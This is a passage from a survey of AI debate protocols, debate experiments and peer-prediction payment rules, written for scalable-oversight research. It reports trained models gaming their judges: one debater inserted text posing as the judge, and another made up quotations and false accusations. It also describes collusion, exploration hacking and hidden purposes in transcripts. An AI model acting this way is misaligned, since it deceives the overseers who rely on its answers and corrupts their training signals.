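Cross-examination reduces the judge's work. Without it, the debaters give the judge complete intermediate states, such as the balances in the ledger, so the judge's work grows with the memory the computation needs. Cross-examination lets the judge go straight to the disputed step and question independent copies of the debaters. Those copies can't coordinate their answers, so a debater who improvises risks contradicting itself. The judge's work then depends on the length of a single question and only logarithmically on the length of the plan.

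People don't always agree, so in the full version Alice predicts probabilities. She might say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. Errors within this tolerance could still add up over a long plan. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if no human-judgment probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. If a plan's answer is "yes" only when 1,000 separate judgments all come out "yes", K must be above 600, because lowering each probability from 1 to 0.999 cuts the chance of a final "yes" from 100% to 37%. If the answer follows a clear majority of the judgments, K can stay small.

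The number of human judgments grows with K² and is already high at K = 1, where the published protocol requires about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. This number provably doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but a practical version would have to use far fewer samples.

A more basic limit is that Alice must write every step in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post about the work, points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that have no short explanation, and considers a case in which the human-readable version would be about as long as the model's entire training data. Alice could instead state the results of her shortcuts and explain only the ones that Bob disputes, but Bob may not know which result is wrong, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

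### Prover-estimator debate: letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to splitting claims into sub-claims, but Bob now estimates probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question, and Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then splits the claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. Alice says whether Bob's earlier estimate was too high, too low or about right, and picks one sub-claim to split in the next round. After d splits, human judgment settles the last claim.

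In a round with k splits still to be settled, counting the current one, Alice earns

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (v − p)

and Bob loses the same amount. Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and s is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. To get v, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities decides which sub-claims count as true, and v is 1 if the claim follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. In the last round, v is the human verdict. If Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.9 but his estimates for the sub-claims imply only 0.6, an Alice who says "too high" expects 0.3 before weighting. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the weights are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Because later rounds count for more, Bob can't profit by lying early and telling the truth late. Alice also receives a small payment at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

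Alice might make an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into ten sub-claims that must all be true for the claim to hold. One is false, but neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice probably picks a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate is off by only 0.01. Alice earns almost nothing because she can't find the flaw herself, whereas in the earlier game Bob would have lost for not finding it.

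The same reply works against an honest Alice whose ten sub-claims are all true. Bob can insist that exactly one is false, and his error on each is again only 0.1. An honest prover therefore needs a more stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever the correct answers to its sub-claims are changed at random, each with probability at most ε. These changes may be correlated. An argument that needs all ten sub-claims has ρ = 10, because falsifying one chosen at random changes each answer with probability 0.1 and always changes the conclusion.

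Now suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 do. To overturn it, someone would have to discredit 10 of the 40. Picking those 10 at random changes each of the 40 with probability 1/4, so ρ = 4.

The theorem uses two conditions: Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly, and her argument is ρ-stable. If both hold for a question, she can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on it, whatever Bob does. But whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average payoff over all questions to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share she answers correctly, so wrong answers lower this limit. If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it, then in every approximate equilibrium she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided each condition fails on at most a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them. This requirement is demanding because, with ρ = 4 and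 three splits, guaranteeing more than 95% correct answers requires each condition to hold on all but about one question in 25,600.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2³𐞥, where q is the number of sub-claims per split. For ten sub-claims, this term alone is about a billion, so the paper treats q as a small constant. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that uses the correct answers, which nobody has during training. It does not show whether ordinary training would find him.

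If no stable argument exists, Alice can't reliably win even when her claim is true, so instability makes the protocol less useful, but not less safe. Commenting on the post that introduced the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes objected that it doesn't solve her original examples and that it rules out any argument in which every step has to be right. Irving agreed that the protocol shouldn't much change people's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. The first version of the theorem also defined stability incorrectly, an error that three new co-authors found and corrected in July 2026. It is not yet known how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving mathematical sub-claims to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

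### Block-sensitivity debate: drawing a sub-claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler game for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on them, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, and the next round is about it. When the splitting ends, the judge decides the remaining claim, and Alice wins only if her answer matches the judge's.

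Suppose Alice claims that most of 60 studies support the drug, and says that 40 do. If the majority claim is false, at least 10 of those 40 must be misdescribed, so checking one of them at random finds a lie at least a quarter of the time. But if she relies on 50 studies out of 99, a single lie is enough to make the majority claim false, and a random check might find it only once in 50 tries, so Bob would object to that argument.

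In general, each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is called the fractional block sensitivity. In the drug example, each of the 40 supporting studies gets a weight of 1/10, so that any 10 of them add up to 1, and the sum is 4. This definition of ρ is equivalent to the earlier one. Bob computes the weights and draws sub-claims in proportion to them. If Alice's conclusion is false, her lies weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so he draws a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, but not whether any of them is true.

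Over d rounds, the chance of exposing a false answer is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. If ρ = 4 and there are three rounds of 60 sub-claims each, the chance is at least 1 in 64. About 293 repetitions would then expose Alice with 99% probability, while the full tree has 216,000 claims at the bottom. Repetition saves no work for an argument like the ledger, in which both halves always have to be right. There ρ = 2 and d = 10, so ρᵈ = 1,024, and Bob might as well check every entry. The halving game needed only one human check because Bob knew where the mistake was.

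Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it has only black-box access to human judgment, meaning that it can obtain people's verdicts but not inspect how they reach them. They assume that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that every split has sensitivity at least ρ. Bob and the judge together must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 90% reliability, they must ask at least 52. This count includes the human verdicts that Bob predicts for himself, just as it would include his 1,024 additions in the ledger.

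The three later protocols compare as follows:

| | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Block-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice provides | Every step in writing | Sub-claims for one branch at a time | Sub-claims and their answers for one branch at a time |
| What Bob provides | The location of an error | Probabilities | A sensitivity check and a random draw |
| When honesty pays | On each question | On average over questions | On each question |
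| Bob's winning strategy | The same against every Alice | Depends on Alice's strategy | The same against every Alice |
| When it can't help | The full argument is too long to write | No stable argument exists | No stable argument exists |

Whether a guarantee holds for each question or only on average matters if some questions are more important than others. A prover who is right on 95% of questions in a prover-estimator debate could be wrong on exactly the ones that matter most. In block-sensitivity debate, honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides on each question, once the debaters repeat the game often enough. A dominant strategy should also be easier to train, because Bob can learn one strategy that works against every Alice instead of adapting whenever she changes.

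If arguments have to be this robust, a second debater may be unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single AI system proves its answer to a judge who spot-checks some of the human judgments involved. These protocols work if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of those judgments were wrong. But they need a full description of the computation in advance, whereas block-sensitivity debate lets Alice choose her sub-claims as she goes.

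### What every version needs

Every version needs a judge who is right about the smallest claims. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out over training but worry about systematic ones. Random errors can also do damage if a single loss counts as proof of a lie. If a judge errs on 1% of the final claims, an honest Alice would have about a 95% chance of losing at least once over the 293 repetitions above. A developer would instead have to compare how often she loses with the judge's usual error rate.

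Systematic errors are harder to deal with because Alice chooses the sub-claims. A commenter on the prover-estimator post asked what happens if people always find unpleasant-sounding claims improbable. Alice could then word her sub-claims to exploit that bias. She could also use the same term in different senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose winning arguments that also serve a hidden purpose, so a transcript can convey other things even when the verdict is correct.

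The honest debater must also be able to do what the protocol requires. In the original game and in doubly-efficient debate, Bob has to find the flaw. In the two more recent protocols he doesn't, but an honest Alice has to do more: she must find a stable argument and answer all its sub-claims correctly. Irving commented on the 2025 post that the theory needs some kind of "B knows what A knows" condition. Two copies of one model might meet it, especially if Bob can see Alice's reasoning, but a stronger Alice could build arguments that Bob can't handle. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that the debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful.

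Finally, training has to reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating Bob several times for each update of Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. Training could still settle on a pair of strategies that looks stable only because neither model has tried anything better. The debaters could also collude. A model might even avoid certain winning arguments on purpose so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

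Buhl and colleagues set out how these pieces would fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take people a week or two, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

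1. Debate training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The first claim requires evidence that the agent isn't holding back during training, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to obtain it reliably. They don't think anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. The fourth claim limits the argument to settings in which a few wrong answers do little harm. That excludes questions such as whether to release a dangerous model, where a single wrong answer could do serious harm.

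## What experiments with debate have found

Most early experiments with debate gave the debaters a text that the judge could not read. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people, mostly from a university debating team, debate questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw only the arguments and some short quotations before choosing between two answers. Judges of these debates chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, the difference disappeared. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models in every role and compared the methods on nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them, but by less on reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything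 the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did little or no better than the judge answering alone.

In consultancy, the judge hears from a single adviser. Researchers assign this consultant one of the two answers at random, so it defends the wrong one half the time, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell a true answer from a false one. Debate can outperform it easily, because a debate judge always hears the case for the right answer and a consultancy judge hears it only half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore tried open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer. Their judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong, so training it to convince such judges could reinforce its own mistakes.

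Judges seem to become more accurate as debaters grow more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants do. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found both effects. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael objected that the AI judge in the consultancy test had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to win and used a better calibrated judge, which still became more accurate as the debaters improved. On claims about COVID-19 and the climate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that a consultant could help AI judges more than a debate did, but that a confidently wrong consultant did much more damage.

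These results bear on two claims that need separate tests. The information claim is that reading a debate helps a judge decide correctly. The incentive claim is that training models to win debates makes them honest. The information claim can be true even if the incentive claim is false. Current models tend to argue better for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so even models that haven't been trained to win debates may inform a judge, and that training could remove the advantage by teaching them to argue well for any answer. A test of the incentive claim has to put the debaters under pressure to win and then check whether their answers have improved.

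### A critic for a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested the information claim without hiding anything from the judge. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, read the solution and declared whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

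They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score for incorrect solutions is high only if the judge rejects most of them and most of the solutions it rejects are incorrect. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

The last column of the table shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution for themselves, first under consultancy and then under debate:

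| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

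The first three gains are statistically significant, though a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first to 7.3 points. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Mainly, judges approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

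Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. One critique is therefore enough, which makes labels less expensive to collect, but the experiment provides little evidence about the longer exchanges on which the theory depends.

The critic in this study was also free to agree with the proposer, and both could win. A commenter on the accompanying post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, said that this sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and the researchers conceded that their format wasn't adversarial. They also didn't train any model on the judges' verdicts. Their results support the information claim for some pairs of models but don't test the incentive claim.

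### Human judges and AI judges

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments. Each participant chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, such as one in the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

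Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy in the consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it finished only about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, and guessing would have given 50%. The effect is therefore real but modest. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, so confidence was some guide to accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

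Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not statistically significant. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title is a little too strong, since at least one AI judge benefited. Carro and colleagues suggest that the AI judges learned little from the debates because they already knew most of the facts from their training. The human judges started with less knowledge, so they had more to gain.

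To make the comparison fairer, the researchers told AI judges to hold a belief about the topic, and this belief was false half the time. Accuracy then started near 50%, and debate raised it to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but to only 52.5% for GPT-5.2. These judges were told both to keep the assigned belief and to revise it for good reasons, so their answers may reflect how they weighed these instructions rather than the arguments. Panels of AI judges did no better overall. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% for three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, although discussion raised it from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven drawn from different models.

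Like the study of code and logic, this one tests only the information claim, because the debaters argued for assigned statements and nobody trained them to win. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

### Training a model to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, came much closer to testing the incentive claim. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI system, instead of a person, grades the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout and could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The researchers had the correct answers but, in the debate runs, used them only to measure the results. They compared three games:

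1. Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
2. Bob, the same model in another role, criticises the solution before the judge decides.
3. Alice replies to Bob's criticism before the judge decides.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes for her, and Bob's was the rest.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own or as a critic's. By 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers held steady for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed close to that peak. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point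 gain is small, but the stability is useful because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has begun to fall and training should stop.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge's verdicts were most reliable when Alice could reply to Bob, less reliable with Bob's criticism alone, and least reliable with no criticism. Alice's accuracy followed the same order. When she could reply, she was nearly as accurate as she had been under the stronger judge with criticism alone. A reply had made no difference under the stronger judge, so extra rounds seem to matter more when the judge is weaker.

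Training made Alice's answers more accurate. When a prompt told her to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore it, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This also happened without Bob, before Alice learned to fool the judge. Training didn't make Bob honest, however. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he got more reward when the judge rejected them, and by late in training he rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, he made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited him to 150 words.

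A further test suggests that part of the problem lies with the judge, because being right did not help Bob much in persuading it. Bob learned to recognise correct solutions well when Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train him to do so, but he improved only slowly when they used it to reward him for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

This experiment is the best evidence so far for the incentive claim, but it covers only one side of one game. Mathematics has definite answers, which may make false arguments easier to expose than in a review of safety research. Only final answers were graded, so Alice could also have reached some of them through bad reasoning.

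### How much the opponent contributes

In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* suggests otherwise. It replaced training with selection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and the researchers selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique to each solution prevented the drop, and selecting the most effective critiques improved accuracy almost no further.

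The difference may come from the method, because selecting among answers to one question can't teach a model a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge this limitation. A fixed critic may no longer be enough against an Alice who has had time to learn such tricks. The selection test also covered only 28 problems, and the debaters' messages alone cost around $500 per problem.

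*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* computes the agents' best moves instead of training them. The agents choose 4 of the 36 squares in a small image to reveal to a judge, who has to say what the image shows. If the judge has learned only from randomly chosen squares, consultancy gets worse as the consultant gets better at choosing, because the consultant finds squares that make a wrong answer look right. Debate does not get worse, but it is never more than 2.9% better than a consultant who reveals squares at random. If the judge learns from the squares that agents actually choose, consultancy does about as well as debate. In this toy problem, the opponent mostly protected a naive judge from exploitation. It did not visibly help the judge decide harder questions, which is the benefit expected from the theorems about debate.

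### No test yet for obfuscated arguments

None of these experiments could detect an obfuscated argument, meaning one with a flaw that neither debater can locate. That would require an argument known to contain such a flaw and a record of whether the dishonest side wins with it. In the reading tasks, Michael and colleagues traced 52% of judges' errors in consultancy to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence, but an opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their format. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment didn't measure whether Bob could have found the errors he missed.

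Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to deal with obfuscation. Their Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, argued about long stories, and a stronger model checked the final sub-claims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% in the main run, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. The prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their evidence doesn't settle this, since models that can't yet break a claim into relevant parts would fail under any incentives.

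They acknowledge that they had no measure of obfuscation, and propose a later test with planted flaws and deeper debates. The evidence for the problem still comes from Barnes and Christiano's debates between people.

All the experiments that measured accuracy also relied on questions with known answers, and even those can be hard to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* dropped several datasets because their answer keys were so often wrong. It is still unknown whether the results carry over to questions without an answer key.

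### Measuring how much more truth earns than lies

Judge accuracy, the usual measure in this field, can be high even when the judge cannot tell true answers from false ones. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a judge who believes whatever answer a model chooses to give. In their trials on school mathematics, a model chose the right answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would also be right over 90% of the time. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so training against it would give a model no reason to be truthful.

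They propose to measure the agent score difference instead:

log p₁ − log p₀

p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to the agent's answer when the agent argues for the true answer, and p₀ is the probability when it argues for the false one. They come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 both times, so the difference is zero.

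Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the agents were several stronger models, some of which had a calculator. They used a version based on the quadratic score, which equals 2(p₁ − p₀) and so can't exceed 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. Rewarding the agent for agreeing with the judge's unaided opinion scored 1.24, and a single argument with no questions, their stand-in for RLHF, scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge can question the agent, scored only 0.28 to 0.37, and the questioning seems to have made the judge easier to mislead.

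This measure tests the incentive claim more directly than judge accuracy does, because it estimates how training would reward truth and lies. But it relies on lies that a current model tells when instructed to, and a model that had practised lying might do better. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying is rewarded more than telling the truth, so the researchers suggest looking at the worst cases too.

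The same comparison works without a judge, since any payment can serve as the agent's score. In the checking example, one rule pays one point when two checkers match. If the other checker is honest, saying "flawed" about a flawed document earns 0.7 points on average, and saying "sound" earns 0.3. For a sound document, saying "sound" earns 0.9 and saying "flawed" earns 0.1. The true answer earns 0.72 points more when averaged over all documents, but a checker whose own check finds a flaw still gains an average of 0.036 points by saying "sound".

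The two figures differ because the first assumes that the agent knows the truth, while a checker has only a signal. For an agent with only a signal, the useful comparison is between reporting that signal and misreporting it, calculated separately for each signal. Comparing two rules also requires putting their payments on a common scale, for example by dividing each rule's payments by the gap between its highest and lowest possible payments. Otherwise a developer could double a rule's score by doubling every payment.

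## Peer prediction: paying an answer for what it reveals about other answers

Peer prediction pays an agent according to how her report relates to a peer's report on the same question. In its simplest form, output agreement, she earns a point if the two reports match. Lehmann traces the idea to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004 to collect labels for pictures. Two players saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word. The game paired players at random and banned some words, which made it hard for players to agree on answers beforehand.

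A player in this game does best by typing whatever the other player is likely to type. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture should still type only "lynx", because her partner probably won't recognise the species.

Output agreement is the flat one-point rule from the checking example. Under it, a checker who saw "flawed" says "sound", because that gives her a 0.518 chance of matching an honest peer, compared with 0.482 for saying "flawed". A principal who pays for agreement will therefore hear too little about rare problems, which may be the ones that matter most.

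### Scoring a report as a forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) describes a way to pay for such reports, with online reviews in mind. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so a reward for agreement would encourage her to hide her bad experience. Under the paper's mechanism, she reports only what she saw. The principal uses her report to calculate how likely a peer is to give each answer, then scores that forecast against the peer's actual answer with a proper scoring rule.

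In the checking example, a report of "flawed" becomes a forecast that the peer will say "flawed" with probability 0.482. A report of "sound" becomes a forecast of 0.146. The quadratic rule, which pays one minus the squared error, then gives these payments:

| | Peer says "flawed" | Peer says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Checker says "flawed" | 0.731 | 0.768 |
| Checker says "sound" | 0.271 | 0.979 |

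If her peer is honest, a checker who saw "flawed" expects a score of 0.750 if she reports it and 0.638 if she says "sound". A checker who saw "sound" expects 0.875 if she reports it and 0.763 if she says "flawed". Saying "flawed" is the cautious choice because it scores about the same whatever the peer says, while "sound" scores well only if the peer agrees.

A checker expects to earn the most by reporting honestly, because an honest report makes the principal submit exactly the forecast that the checker believes. This holds only if the peer is honest too, so honesty is an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy. If everyone always says "sound", everyone earns 0.979, more than honest checkers earn. Different signals must also lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and show that it fails only by coincidence.

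To compute the forecasts, the principal must know the prior, meaning how often documents are flawed and how often checkers err. Under the quadratic rule, a checker maximizes her expected payment by choosing the report that produces the forecast closer to her own. If the principal wrongly thinks that 70% of documents are flawed, the forecasts become 0.67 for "flawed" and 0.36 for "sound". A checker who saw "flawed" still has a forecast of 0.48, which is closer to 0.36, so she falsely reports "sound". Output agreement is an extreme case of the same mistake, since it pays as if the two forecasts were 1 and 0.

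Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from past ratings. A review site can do this because customers have already rated thousands of similar products, but a developer asking whether an unfamiliar kind of AI system is safe has no past ratings to use.

The payments must also make reading the document worthwhile. Against honest peers, a checker who never opens it and always says "sound" averages 0.823 points, while one who reads it and reports honestly averages 0.848. If reading takes $5 worth of a checker's time, the principal must pay more than $200 per point. The principal can then subtract a fixed amount from every payment, which lowers the bill without changing the incentives.

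### Replacing the prior with more questions

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use other questions in place of the prior. They wanted to reward effort as well as honesty in settings such as online courses where students grade one another. If each checker reads several similar documents, the principal can estimate how often two checkers would agree by chance by measuring how often their reports on different documents match.

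In the simplest version, a checker gains a point if she and a peer agree about the same document. She loses a point if her report on a second document matches the peer's report on a third. She doesn't know which documents the principal will use for which comparison.

A checker who always says "sound" now gains nothing on average, because an honest peer says "sound" 78% of the time in both comparisons. If a checker saw "flawed" and says so, she matches the peer's report on the same document with probability 0.482 and a report on another document with probability 0.22, a difference of 0.262 in her favour. If she says "sound" instead, the probabilities are 0.518 and 0.78, a difference of 0.262 against her. The rule rewards her for saying "flawed" because the peer is more likely than usual to say it about this document, even though the peer is still more likely to say "sound".

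This mechanism handles only two possible answers and assumes that honest checkers agree more often than chance. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended it to more answers with the correlated agreement mechanism, which counts two different answers as a match if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose checkers can report no flaw, a minor flaw or a major one, and often disagree about whether a flaw is minor or major. The principal would count "minor" and "major" as a match, so a checker might lose nothing by calling a major flaw minor.

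The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. Shnayder and colleagues call it informed truthfulness, which means that no equilibrium pays more than honesty and that ignoring the documents pays strictly less. The principal also has to know which answers tend to occur together. If the principal learns this from a limited number of questions, the guarantee is only approximate.

### Why distorting a signal can't add information

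Kong and Schoenebeck found a common principle behind these rules. They propose paying each agent the mutual information between her report and a peer's. The standard measure, due to Claude Shannon, is

Σ P(x, y) ln [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of reports x and y. For two honest checkers, the joint probabilities are:

| | Peer says "flawed" | Peer says "sound" |
|---|---|---|
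| Checker says "flawed" | 0.106 | 0.114 |
| Checker says "sound" | 0.114 | 0.666 |

The formula gives 0.050. If the reports were independent, it would give zero.

A dishonest agent garbles her signal, which means she applies some rule to it, possibly a random one, and reports the result. Garbling can't raise the mutual information, because anyone who knew her signal could garble it the same way, so her report can't reveal more about the peer than her signal does. The mutual information falls from 0.050 to 0.021 if she reports only half the flaws she sees, and to zero if she always says "sound".

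This fact, called the data processing inequality, holds whatever the peer does with his own signal, so honesty would be a dominant strategy if the principal could pay exactly the mutual information. Dasgupta and Ghosh's average payment for honest reports is also a kind of mutual information, which sums the absolute differences between P(x, y) and P(x) P(y) instead of using logarithms.

The argument assumes that each agent works only from her own signal. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) points out that the argument can fail if agents add shared but unhelpful material to their reports. For example, if two checkers insert the same irrelevant sentence, their reports predict each other better but contain no more information about the document.

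### The determinant mechanism

The principal sees reports on a limited number of questions, not the joint probabilities, so the mutual information has to be estimated. If the estimate is biased, honesty is only approximately the best strategy. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, solved this with a measure based on the determinant of the table of joint probabilities. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc. For honest checkers it is

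0.106 × 0.666 − 0.114 × 0.114 = 0.0576

If one checker always says "sound", her row for "flawed" contains only zeros, so the determinant is 0.

For two agents and questions with C possible answers, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Give both agents the same questions, at least 2C of them, in separate random orders, and don't let them communicate.
2. Divide the questions into two groups of at least C each.
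3. For each group, make a table that counts how often each pair of answers occurs.
4. Compute the determinant of each table.
5. Pay each agent the product of the two determinants.

With more than two agents, each agent's payment is the sum of her pairwise payments with all her peers. The principal needs no prior, and four documents are enough for yes-or-no questions.

The principal multiplies two determinants because a single one can have the wrong sign. On average, each is proportional to the determinant of the joint probabilities, which is negative if the agents tend to give opposite answers. The average of the product is proportional to the square of that determinant, which can't be negative. In Kong's illustration, two agents who tend to disagree on 11 yes-or-no questions produce determinants of −6 and −4, so each agent earns the product, 24.

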